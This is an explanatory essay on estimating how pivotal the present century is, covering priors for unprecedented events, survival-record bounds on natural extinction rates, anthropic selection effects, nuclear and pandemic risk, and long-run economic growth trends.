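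Ord conceded that a vague starting point causes problems, but said it matters much less when counting people, because so few lived in the early period. One commenter pointed out that the uniform prior also needs a starting date. Another answered that it needs an end date as well, so Ord's approach at least involves one fewer arbitrary choice.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event first becomes much more likely. For example, the years before a building was constructed shouldn't count as years in which it survived. If only modern technology makes extinction or lock-in a serious possibility, most of the 2,000 centuries provide little evidence about the chance of either, and the estimate for this century should rise. If no starting date stands out, the post suggests trying several and averaging the results.

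MacAskill was less sure of his next objection, that the rule gives overlapping hypotheses the same probability. For example, hedonistic utilitarian, preference utilitarian, Kantian and fascist values have never been locked in, so on the people clock each lock-in would get a 5% chance this century. The four add up to 20%, yet lock-in of any kind also gets 5%. With enough value systems on the list, lock-in this century would seem almost certain.

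Ord's answer was to give each event its own starting probability by estimating the period in which it would have had an even chance of happening. Fascist lock-in would get a longer period than lock-in in general. Laplace's rule would then be used only to update the estimate as time passes without the event.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes a similar fix, and argues that the original rule usually exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events. In 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war. The post replaces 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2), where n is the number of past trials without the event, and chooses M to make the first estimate reasonable. Suppose we divide everyone who has ever lived into 20 groups, each the size of today's population, and think the first group had a 1 in 50 chance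 of seeing the event. M is then 48. If none of the 20 groups saw the event, the chance for the next group is 1/70, or 1.4%, compared with about 5% under the original rule.

### An event that should have happened already

William Kiely asked how likely it was, on Ord's prior, that the most influential century was already in the past. Ord replied that it was quite likely, and that this was a problem for his own prior but not for MacAskill's. The chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is only 1 in 2,001 with Laplace's version and about 1 in 79 with Jeffreys's.

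Ord thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out. The result gives some support to people who suspect that the decisive moment has already come, perhaps when the major religions took shape. But MacAskill thought we could be very confident that at least one kind of event, a lock-in after which everyone has the same values, had not happened. He argued that 2,000 centuries without such an event should move us a long way from Ord's priors and towards a very low hazard rate.

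Statisticians had long known of a related problem with Laplace's rule, which gives zero probability to an event never happening, however long the world goes without one. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave "never" a starting probability of one half and used Laplace's prior for the rest. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that after n periods without the event, the chance of it happening in the next is then 1/(n + 2)², because a long run without the event makes "never" much more probable. After 2,000 centuries, this chance is about 1 in 4 million, even lower than MacAskill's figure. After 20 population-sized groups, it is about 0.2%.

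Value lock-in may never happen, because it may be unachievable. "Never" is much harder to defend for extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, but an extremely low hazard rate would have almost the same effect on the estimate for this century.

### Mixing the two priors

Ord also argued that people don't need to be sure of his prior for it to matter. Someone undecided between his prior and MacAskill's could average them, and even a modest weight on Ord's would make the result much higher than MacAskill's. How much higher depends on when they average the two.

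Consider a mixed prior that puts 90% weight on a uniform prior over a million centuries and 10% on Ord's, using the century clock. Under the uniform prior, the chance of 2,000 quiet centuries is 99.8%, and the chance that this century is the pivotal one, given those quiet centuries, is 1 in 998,000.

If we apply the weights after both priors have taken the quiet centuries into account, the result with Laplace's version is

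0.9 × 1/998,000 + 0.1 × 1/2,002 ≈ 1 in 20,000

Nearly all of this comes from Ord's prior. But if we choose the weights first, the quiet centuries also count as evidence about which prior is right. Laplace's prior made them very unlikely, so its weight falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 1/2,001) / (0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 1/2,001) ≈ 0.006%

Ord's prior has so little weight that it hardly affects the average. Jeffreys's version keeps a weight of 0.14%, which raises the final figure by about a third.

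| Chance of the event this century | Ord's prior from Laplace | Ord's prior from Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's prior alone | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4,002 |
| 90:10 mixture, weights applied after the quiet centuries | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 90:10 mixture, weights chosen before them | 1 in 970,000 | 1 in 740,000 |
| Uniform prior alone | 1 in 998,000 | 1 in 998,000 |

When MacAskill raised this point, Ord said he had been assuming that the weights came afterwards. He allowed that choosing them beforehand might be better, and that this would reduce or even remove the effect he had claimed. Choosing them beforehand is better for anyone whose weights do not already reflect the quiet centuries, because otherwise the strongest evidence against Ord's prior does not affect how much they trust it.

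But Laplace's prior does so badly here mainly because it gives the event an even chance of happening in the first century. Suppose instead, as Ord himself suggests, that there was an even chance over the first 100,000 years. The chance of 200,000 years without the event is then 1/3, and the chance of the event this century is still about 1 in 3,000. An initial 10% weight on this prior falls only to 3.6%, and the mixture gives about 1 in 78,000, which is 13 times the uniform figure.

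Anyone who has already seen the record could make it look unsurprising by choosing a long enough period. MacAskill suggested spreading weight over a family of priors and using the quiet centuries to update those weights, which avoids this problem. Ord liked the idea, but neither of them calculated the result.

### Other proposals

One commenter argued that total ignorance leads to an exponential prior. Someone who woke up knowing nothing about the world would give some probability that the most important time falls in the next ten days, given that it is still to come. Someone who woke up equally ignorant a century later should give the same probability. The exponential distribution is the only continuous one with this property. It favours early centuries, but how strongly depends on its mean, which ignorance doesn't determine. A mean of a million centuries gives each of the next few centuries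 about a 1 in a million chance, much like MacAskill's prior, while a mean of a thousand gives about 1 in 1,000. Averaging over many possible means produces a slower decline, as in Laplace's rule.

Another commenter preferred to average over many simple patterns of influence over time, with more weight on the simpler ones. Influence might be uniform, rise steadily, fall steadily, or have a single peak or trough, probably near one end of history. Assuming a big future, they at first put the chance that the most influential moment was in the past at 20%, and the chance that it would come in the next ten centuries at 1%. They then raised these figures to over 50% and to 2%, because causes come before their effects, which favours early times. If the 2% is spread evenly over the ten centuries, this century gets 0.2%, which is between Ord's results for the two clocks.

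Ord doubted that a uniform prior with an arbitrary end was any simpler than an exponential one with an arbitrary mean. He also thought that a peak at the end of history would matter less than it seemed to. Nobody knows when history will end, so a forecast made in years spreads the late peak over a huge range of dates, often leaving only the early peak. Ord granted that the early peak spreads out somewhat too, because humanity has no exact starting date.

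Past events offer some evidence about which kind of prior works. One commenter noted that under a uniform prior, it would have seemed very unlikely that humanity's first million years would include agriculture, the modern world and a journey to the Moon. Another replied that under priors like Ord's, it would have seemed unlikely that these things would take so long. The second commenter also distinguished "firsts" from "mosts". The first year with a person named Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time. Extinction and lock-in are firsts, while the most influential century is a most. The commenter still suspected that periods with many firsts would tend to be unusually influential, which would justify giving early centuries some extra weight, though less than Laplace's rule does.

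A donor deciding whether to give now or save can ignore the possibility that the most influential century is in the past. One commenter pointed out that if influence mostly declines over time, the first generations had the most, and ours has more than any later one. The hinge hypothesis would then be false, but the donor would have no better time to save for. The commenter was agnostic about whether influence does decline, but thought the chance was certainly above 1 in 100,000 and arguably above 5%.

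## How often catastrophe strikes: the survival record as an anchor

MacAskill and Ord disagreed about how to turn 2,000 quiet centuries into a probability because they started from different priors. We can do a more limited calculation without a prior, by working out how likely humanity was to survive this long at each possible hazard rate and rejecting the rates at which it would almost certainly have died out by now.

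### Which rates humanity could have survived

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did this for natural extinction. They included every danger our distant ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and left out dangers people create, such as nuclear weapons. A record of survival covers even natural hazards nobody has discovered, because those would have killed people too, whereas adding up separate estimates for each known hazard would miss them.

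The study assumes a constant extinction rate of μ per year, which is a good approximation for many groups of species. The probability of surviving t years is then

e^(−μt)

This probability, treated as a function of μ, is the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humanity has lasted t years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species has an 82% chance of lasting that long if its extinction rate is 1 in a million per year, but a chance of only about 1 in 500 million if the rate is 1 in 10,000 per year.

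Snyder-Beattie and colleagues draw two main lines. Survival for 200,000 years would have had a 1 in 10 chance at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, so they are modestly confident that the true rate is lower. It would have had a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000 per year, so they are almost certain that the rate is below that. A longer record gives tighter limits. Converted to centuries, they are:

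| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate per century that gives survival a 1 in 10 chance | Rate per century that gives survival a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

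These are upper limits, not best guesses. A likelihood of 1 in 10 does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is that high, because someone who started with strong reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one. The two figures match if every rate was considered equally likely at the start. In that case, there is a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 870 per century, and the average rate is 1 in 2,000, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gave for the same record.

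The 1 in 8,700 limit in the last row applies to us only if our species is about as hard to kill off as the whole genus *Homo* was. For much of the past two million years, several species of *Homo* were alive at once, so a disaster could have wiped out one without ending the genus. The 200,000-year limits don't need this assumption, so they are safer to rely on.

If the rate has varied, the same method gives an upper limit on its average over the whole period. A danger that appeared in the last century, however large, would hardly change an average over 2,000 centuries.

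### Other species and known disasters

The limits would look doubtful if similar species died out much faster than the limits allow. The highest median rate among the fossil estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 5,600 per century for each species. Humans might do better than a typical mammal, because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

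Our closest relatives also lasted a long time. *Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median for hominin species, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the average species would last only 14,000 years. Some of these relatives probably died out because of competition from our own ancestors, so their record reflects more than natural disasters.

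Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then looked for any known hazard that strikes more often than their limits allow. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, huge outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur about once in 32 million years, and dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer still. There have been five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, and even if 13 lesser ones are included, the rate is only about one in 30 million years.

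Supervolcanoes are the exception, with one estimate putting eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years. The study says this rate exceeds its most cautious limit, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly below that limit of 1 in 14,000. The rate is well above the limit of 1 in 87,000, so if that limit is right, most such eruptions must be survivable. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the largest in two million years, supports this. Researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but later excavations showed that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

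### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Humanity's survival record might be biased by an observation selection effect, because nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. If intelligent species need a very long time to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if most intelligent species die out early.

To measure the possible bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step they call observerhood, the point at which a species can collect and analyse data on its own survival. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, taking it as given that humanity reached this point. They model the timing of observerhood in four ways:

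- It comes from a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible, which is equally likely at any time.
- It comes from a single event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- It takes several chance steps in sequence.
- It takes a fixed amount of time, with no element of chance.

If observerhood comes quickly in the first three models, there is almost no bias. The surprise is how little bias the first model produces even if observerhood is extremely slow. As the chance of the event falls towards zero, the likelihood approaches

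(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

The extra factor raises the 1 in 870 limit only to about 1 in 530 per century, and the 1 in 140 limit to about 1 in 120.

The bias stays small because species that face a high extinction rate and still become observers must usually do so early. Suppose species of some kind typically die out after 1,000 years, but would need a million years on average to become observers if they survived. Almost all of them die out without studying their past. The few that do become observers look back on a record of about 1,000 years on average, because those that would take longer are usually dead by then. A 200,000-year record is therefore still strong evidence against high extinction rates.

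The fourth model removes this protection, because nobody can become an observer early. If observerhood takes τ years, the likelihood is

e^(−μ(t − τ))

and only the time since observerhood counts as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, 5,000 years are left, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year has a likelihood of 61%. The second and third models behave in much the same way if the chance rises very steeply or there are a great many steps.

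Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject such models as too confident. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 500 million (the study gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also allow for some chance that science develops unusually fast. The multiple-step model needs 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, and with that many steps the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is far below one in a trillion. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing was flexible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

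### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

The worry about selection effects predates the study. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) considered disasters that would sterilise a whole region of space. It argued that if intelligent life needs billions of years to evolve, the Earth's survival so far cannot show that such disasters are rare, because anyone asking the question must live somewhere that escaped. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions, and concluded that historical frequencies systematically understate the rate of events that could wipe out observers.

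In one example, each period has a 50% chance of an eruption that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. In the histories where humanity survives, only about 1 period in 11 had an eruption. Survivors who rely on that frequency would seem to underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose that humanity has lived through 110 periods and ten eruptions, and we want to compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11:

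- Surviving all 110 periods is much easier if eruptions are rare. Survival favours the lower rate by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁴.
- Among histories with survivors, ten eruptions is what we would expect at the higher rate, and surprisingly many at the lower one. This favours the higher rate by a factor of about 800,000.
- Together they favour the lower rate by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸.

The selection effect is real but far weaker than the evidence from survival. Overall, the best estimate of the rate of catastrophe is its frequency in the record, as with coin flips.

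Thomas makes the same objection to the models of observerhood. They take the existence of human observers as given and count only the 200,000 years as further evidence. But the existence of observers is itself evidence that humanity did not die out early. When we count everything we know, the likelihood of each extinction rate μ is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that survivors would have become observers by now. That chance is the same for every extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare them. The original limits on the extinction rate therefore hold even if observerhood takes a fixed 200,000 years.

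This is easier to accept if we imagine a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. She could have found that humans had died out, but she finds that they have survived for 200,000 years. Nobody would object if she concluded that their extinction rate was low. A human scientist has the same facts about the Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why the scientist should reach a different conclusion just because no human could have observed human extinction.

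By contrast, a researcher who recruits centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100, because everyone recruited must have lived that long, whatever they ate. If the researcher had picked the group at random in childhood and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas's case depends on treating humanity more like the group picked in childhood.

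This is still open to dispute, because Thomas assumes that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when an event affects how many people will exist. Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption without self-indication may disagree, for the same reason that they may accept the doomsday argument. But the dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk, since the correction in the single-event model is less than a factor of two, and the fossil record of other mammals does not depend on whether humans survived to study it.

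### A stable hazard and a more fragile society

The survival record applies to the present only if natural disasters are no more dangerous to us than they were to our ancestors. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) doubts this. He accepts that it would be a strange coincidence if asteroids or eruptions became more frequent just as civilisation arose. But the harm also depends on how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, and both have changed greatly.

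Solar storms are his clearest case. The Carrington event, a storm in 1859, disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often storms that strong occur range from once a century to once in 500 years, so humanity has probably lived through hundreds of them. These storms did no harm for nearly all of history. Today, one could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines, with estimated costs of up to trillions of dollars. In 1967, a weaker storm interfered with an American missile warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it to prepare for an attack.

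Small asteroids could cause a similar mistake. Baum counts seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that led to some kind of military reaction. Modern medicine protects people from disease, but air travel can spread a pathogen that might once have killed a single isolated band and left no trace for archaeologists. Eruptions too small to threaten a world of hunter-gatherers could now disrupt a shipping lane or the production of computer chips. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* estimates that very large eruptions, pandemics and geomagnetic storms each recur at least once every few hundred years on average.

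Most of these examples are about the collapse of civilisation and not extinction, so they don't contradict the 2019 study, whose limits apply only to extinction. Baum replies that collapse might matter nearly as much in the long run if the survivors never recovered. He also thinks extinction itself might have become more likely in some cases. For instance, a population with no subsistence farmers would struggle to survive a disaster that left subsistence farming as the only way to stay alive.

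Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They calculate how much modern conditions would have to increase a natural risk for it to exceed their limits. Someone who thinks that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern life has made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors, or 870 times on the strictest limit. Most of that risk would then come from the way people live now. Baum gives no estimate of his own for extinction or collapse, and calls his conclusions tentative. His argument is a good reason not to apply the 1 in 870 limit to civilisation, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for the species.

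### Eighty-one years without a catastrophe

For dangers that humans make, the natural starting date is 1945, when the first nuclear weapons were built and used. In the 81 years since then, there has been no existential catastrophe, and 74 years of the century remain. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through the next year is 82/83, the chance of getting through the year after that is 83/84, and so on. Over 74 years, this gives

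82/83 × 83/84 × … × 155/156 = 82/156 ≈ 53%

so the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 47%. Jeffreys's prior, which gives more weight to very low rates, lowers this to 28%.

MacAskill's objection about overlapping hypotheses applies to these numbers. The rule gives the same 47% for a nuclear war that kills a million people as for one that kills everyone, although the second must be less likely.

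As Sevilla and Erdil explain, Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary occurrence to the record. This makes little difference in absolute terms over a long record, but after 81 years the rule treats zero catastrophes roughly as if there had been one. They warn against relying on it when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Jeffreys's prior adds half an occurrence instead, and a rule Baum uses for systems that have never failed adds about a third, but none of these amounts comes from evidence about nuclear weapons.

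Trying other priors shows how much the answer depends on them. We can set the chance of catastrophe in the first year to a more reasonable value, as the adjusted rule does, or follow Haldane and start with even odds that the event will never happen.

| Prior | Chance of catastrophe in 74 years, with no record | Same chance after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 99% | 47% |
| Jeffreys | 93% | 28% |
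| Even odds of "never", otherwise Laplace | 49% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 in the first year | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 in the first year | 0.73% | 0.73% |

The survival record has a large effect only on priors that put a high probability on catastrophe almost at once. Under Laplace's prior, humanity had a 1 in 82 chance of getting this far. A modest initial estimate of the risk hardly changes after 81 years without a catastrophe.

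The likelihood method that worked so well for natural risks is equally uninformative here. Even if the risk of catastrophe were about 2.8% per year, which would mean an 88% chance of catastrophe by 2100, humanity would have had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945. By the same 1 in 10 threshold, 200,000 years of survival limit natural risk to 1 in 870 per century, whereas 81 years rule out almost no estimates. If the true risk were Ord's one in six per century, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving since 1945. If it were 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 99.9%, so the Bayes factor between these two very different views is only 1.16.

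Starting in 1945 may also count too many safe years for newer technologies. If a danger has existed for only ten years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of catastrophe over the next 74 at 87%. The estimate is higher because there is less evidence, so it is not a finding about the technology.

### What nuclear near misses can add

Near misses seem to let us learn more from a short record. An airline can learn from engine failures that didn't cause a crash, and historians of the Cold War have many alarming incidents to study. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and links them to 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin.

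Experts disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war, which makes it hard to calculate a probability from them. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis and Pelopidas describe many incidents as having come quite close. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that nothing since the Second World War had come close. Accounts differ even on a famous case from the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to allow the launch. According to others, Arkhipov helped to calm the commander down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

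This disagreement greatly affects any estimate. Excluding the Second World War, the collection contains 59 incidents over about 73 years, or 0.8 per year. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of starting a nuclear war, the risk would be about 4% per year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 0.08%. The absence of nuclear war is some evidence against the 1 in 20 figure, because 59 incidents that dangerous would have had only about a 5% chance of passing without one. It is little help in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

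The count of nuclear close calls is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett contrasts nuclear weapons with anaesthesia, where accidents and near misses are frequent enough to study and doctors have learned from them to make operations much safer. Governments have strong reasons to hide nuclear close calls, so more may come to light, and the known ones probably come disproportionately from countries that open their archives.

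Contemporary judgements are another source. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), US intelligence agencies in autumn 2022 saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before they were encircled, so nobody can check the estimate. It also concerned only a limited battlefield strike. A president in a crisis has no frequencies to consult either, so these figures are best read as evidence of how seriously well-informed people took the danger.

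Rough estimates can still be useful. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who studies the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, points out that a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per year would be acceptable, whereas at 1% per year a child born today would probably live to see a nuclear war. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could still distinguish these two cases. Rethink Priorities combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% per year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. If those rates stayed constant, the chances by 2100 would be about 56% and 25%.

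To estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war, we need to know what share of nuclear wars would kill everyone, and no war has provided evidence about that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try 0.1%. Combined with the 1.1% rate, this gives about a 1 in 1,200 chance of extinction by 2100. A share of 1% would give about 1 in 120, and the list of near misses can't show which is closer. Selection effects matter little here, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

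### Pandemics, wars and collapsed societies

Pandemics have a longer record, but their rate depends heavily on how severe a pandemic must be to count. Baum cites an estimate of 1.6% per year for pandemics that kill at least 0.1% of the world's population. Covid-19 passed that threshold, at least on estimates that include unrecorded deaths. If the rate stays constant, the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 is about 70%.

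Sevilla and Erdil look at a much higher threshold, pandemics that kill more than 3% of humanity. They find three on Wikipedia's list, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century. The first doesn't count as evidence because the record is defined to start with it. Their formula, which adds back an imaginary occurrence, gives about an 11% chance of another by 2100. There are no cases of pandemics that killed everyone, and extending the trend from 0.1% to 3% and then to 100% assumes that the same process produces all three. But a disease that kills its hosts too quickly may stop spreading, and islands and remote communities can cut themselves off. Engineered pathogens could have combinations of traits that natural selection rarely produces, so even a complete record would be a poor guide to them.

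Wars raise the same problem. The Second World War, the deadliest, killed about 3% of the world's population. That is strong evidence that industrial states will kill tens of millions of people, but weak evidence about a war that could destroy every society at once.

Collapsed societies are more useful for questions about recovery, because many states and empires have fallen and others have replaced them. But the survivors usually had neighbours with working farms, governments and trade. Modern global civilisation has never collapsed, so nobody has seen what happens without such neighbours. Baum notes that Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably rebuild, but that a more detailed 2019 study, to which he contributed, was less optimistic. He also mentions a proposal that solar storms as strong as the Carrington event knock out each new electrical civilisation before it can spread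 beyond its planet. We can't test that idea against past empires that did not run on electricity.

Lists of ancient collapses can help estimate how often governments fail and how long regions take to recover, but they include no failure that was both global and permanent.

### From survival to pivotality

The low natural rate has some bearing on the time of perils view. If Ord is right that this century's total risk is one in six, that is at least 145 times the natural risk, which is at most 1 in 870. Nearly all of the total must then come from things people do or have made, so the hazard rate must have risen sharply in recent times, which is half of what the view requires. But this depends on accepting Ord's estimate, which the record since 1945 cannot confirm.

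The survival record also helps show how safe later centuries would be. Suppose later generations removed every human-made danger but did nothing more about natural ones. In Thorstad's model, with a risk of one in six this century, cutting that risk by 1% of its value would be worth about 1.5 centuries of human life if natural risk were 1 in 870 per century, and about 15 centuries if it were 1 in 8,700. A future of billions of years requires a risk far below both of these upper limits. People who expect such a future must therefore assume either that natural risk is already that low or that humanity will learn to deflect asteroids, survive eruptions and eventually leave the Earth.

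None of these figures measures how pivotal this century is, because an extinction rate does not show whether anyone can change that rate. Value lock-in doesn't appear in a survival record at all, since a species whose values were fixed forever would still be counted as surviving.

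## What long-run trends say about the present century

The present is unusual in some ways whatever happens with AI or engineered pathogens. The economy is growing much faster than it did for most of history, everybody still lives on one planet, and serious research on AI is only about 70 years old. These facts make it more likely that this century is pivotal. But people keep learning more about how to affect the distant future, which suggests that later generations will have more influence.

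### Growth that has to end

World output grew by about 3.3% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. MacAskill uses an argument from the economist Robin Hanson to show that growth of even 2% a year can't continue for 10,000 years. At that rate, the economy would grow to about 10⁸⁶ times its present size. The galaxy contains roughly 10⁶⁷ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁹ times today's world output.

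If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, there would be one present-day world economy for every atom after about 7,800 years. Karnofsky similarly concludes that today's growth can last for at most about another 80 centuries. Settling other galaxies would not help, because nobody could even cross the Milky Way, which is 100,000 light years wide, in that time. Output can grow without using more materials, and MacAskill notes that the US economy once grew by about 50% over 20 years with no increase in energy use. But getting the output of today's world economy from a single atom would require a far larger gain in efficiency.

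Karnofsky adds that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the period of fast growth we live in will therefore be a tiny part of its history.

MacAskill considers today's fast growth the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, those inventions will probably come while people are inventing quickly. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around now. But MacAskill also thinks fast growth can reduce influence, because long-term plans soon become useless when technology changes quickly. In a stable world, altruists can plan centuries ahead and face little competition, since most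 people care about the short term.

### Acceleration or slowdown

Economic growth has sped up over history, and it might do so again. Hanson divides the past into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew at a fairly steady rate within each mode, and each new mode was about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson takes this pattern, which rests on only two transitions, as weak evidence that another mode could begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

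David Roodman, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to the history of world output. Karnofsky reports that extending the curve leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. An accelerating curve can produce a date like this because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the economy doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. No real economy can do that, so the trend would have to break by that date.

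One explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop in which a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and MacAskill cites evidence that growth is now slowing in the most advanced economies. He also cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how a shrinking population could end growth. In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

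Karnofsky replies that the last two centuries may be a "blip". AI that can do research could restore the feedback loop, because a larger economy could run more of this AI without waiting for children to grow up. He does not treat Roodman's dates as his main forecast, and he cites another Open Philanthropy report which found both stagnation and explosive growth, defined as growth above 30% a year, plausible. At 30%, the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 21 years at the 2024 rate. Karnofsky may well be right, but his reply relies on a view about AI and not on growth data alone.

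### Living on one planet

If humanity spreads through the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation with many planets. MacAskill gives three reasons why the period before that spread might be unusually influential. First, a single disaster could kill everyone. Second, the population and economy are still small, so a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total. Third, almost anyone can contact anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message takes four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

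MacAskill doubts that the danger of a single disaster is much of a reason to think this century pivotal. He puts the chance of a major asteroid collision at about 1 in 100 million per year, even without efforts to prevent one. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95% of those above 1 kilometre. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are more numerous and better equipped. He thinks survivors would very probably rebuild civilisation if it collapsed. Farming began independently in several places, and one American mine still has more recoverable coal than the whole world used between 1770 and 1830. Like Thorstad, he thinks settling other planets would offer little protection against larger dangers such as hostile AI.

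He finds the small size of today's civilisation more persuasive, and thinks it should greatly raise the probability of the hinge hypothesis. Carl Shulman went further in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. When people settle other galaxies, the population could be billions of times larger than when they settled the first stars. Shulman thought this difference would outweigh almost any advantage the later period might have per unit of resources. MacAskill answered that even a very small population has no influence if it has no pivotal opportunities or doesn't know how to use them. Another commenter pointed out that the present population has to be small compared with later ones. If every generation were a tenth of its size, each person would control a larger share of resources but could affect fewer lives, and the two effects would cancel.

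All three features could last for a long time. MacAskill thinks that if growth slows, humanity may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. It may then spend even longer confined to the solar system, where light crosses the whole asteroid belt in about an hour. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he also allows that settlement of other stars could begin soon after AI starts to improve itself. This much faster schedule depends on AI, as does Karnofsky's "blip".

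### From one in ten million to one in a thousand

Karnofsky uses facts of this kind to replace the prior of less than 1 in 10 million that comes from counting every century of a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. He asks when humanity might launch a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy. Human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. So he thinks it reasonable to expect the launch within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of happening within 10,000. Both lead to the same figure for a single century:

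1 ÷ 1,000 centuries = 1 in 1,000

10% ÷ 100 centuries = 1 in 1,000

This raises the odds about 10,000-fold without any specific argument about AI, mostly because the period is shorter. The random draw covers billions of years, most of them after the launch, while Karnofsky counts only the centuries in which the launch could happen.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, Karnofsky assumes that the most important century is the one when the galactic civilisation begins. An earlier century could matter more if it determined who would control the launch and what values they would have. Second, he assumes a 10% chance of a launch within 10,000 years. If the chance is 1%, the figure drops to 1 in 10,000. Third, he treats every century in the period as equally likely. If the whole 10% falls within the next thousand years, the figure rises to 1 in 100. It is hard to choose between these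 numbers without a theory of the technologies involved.

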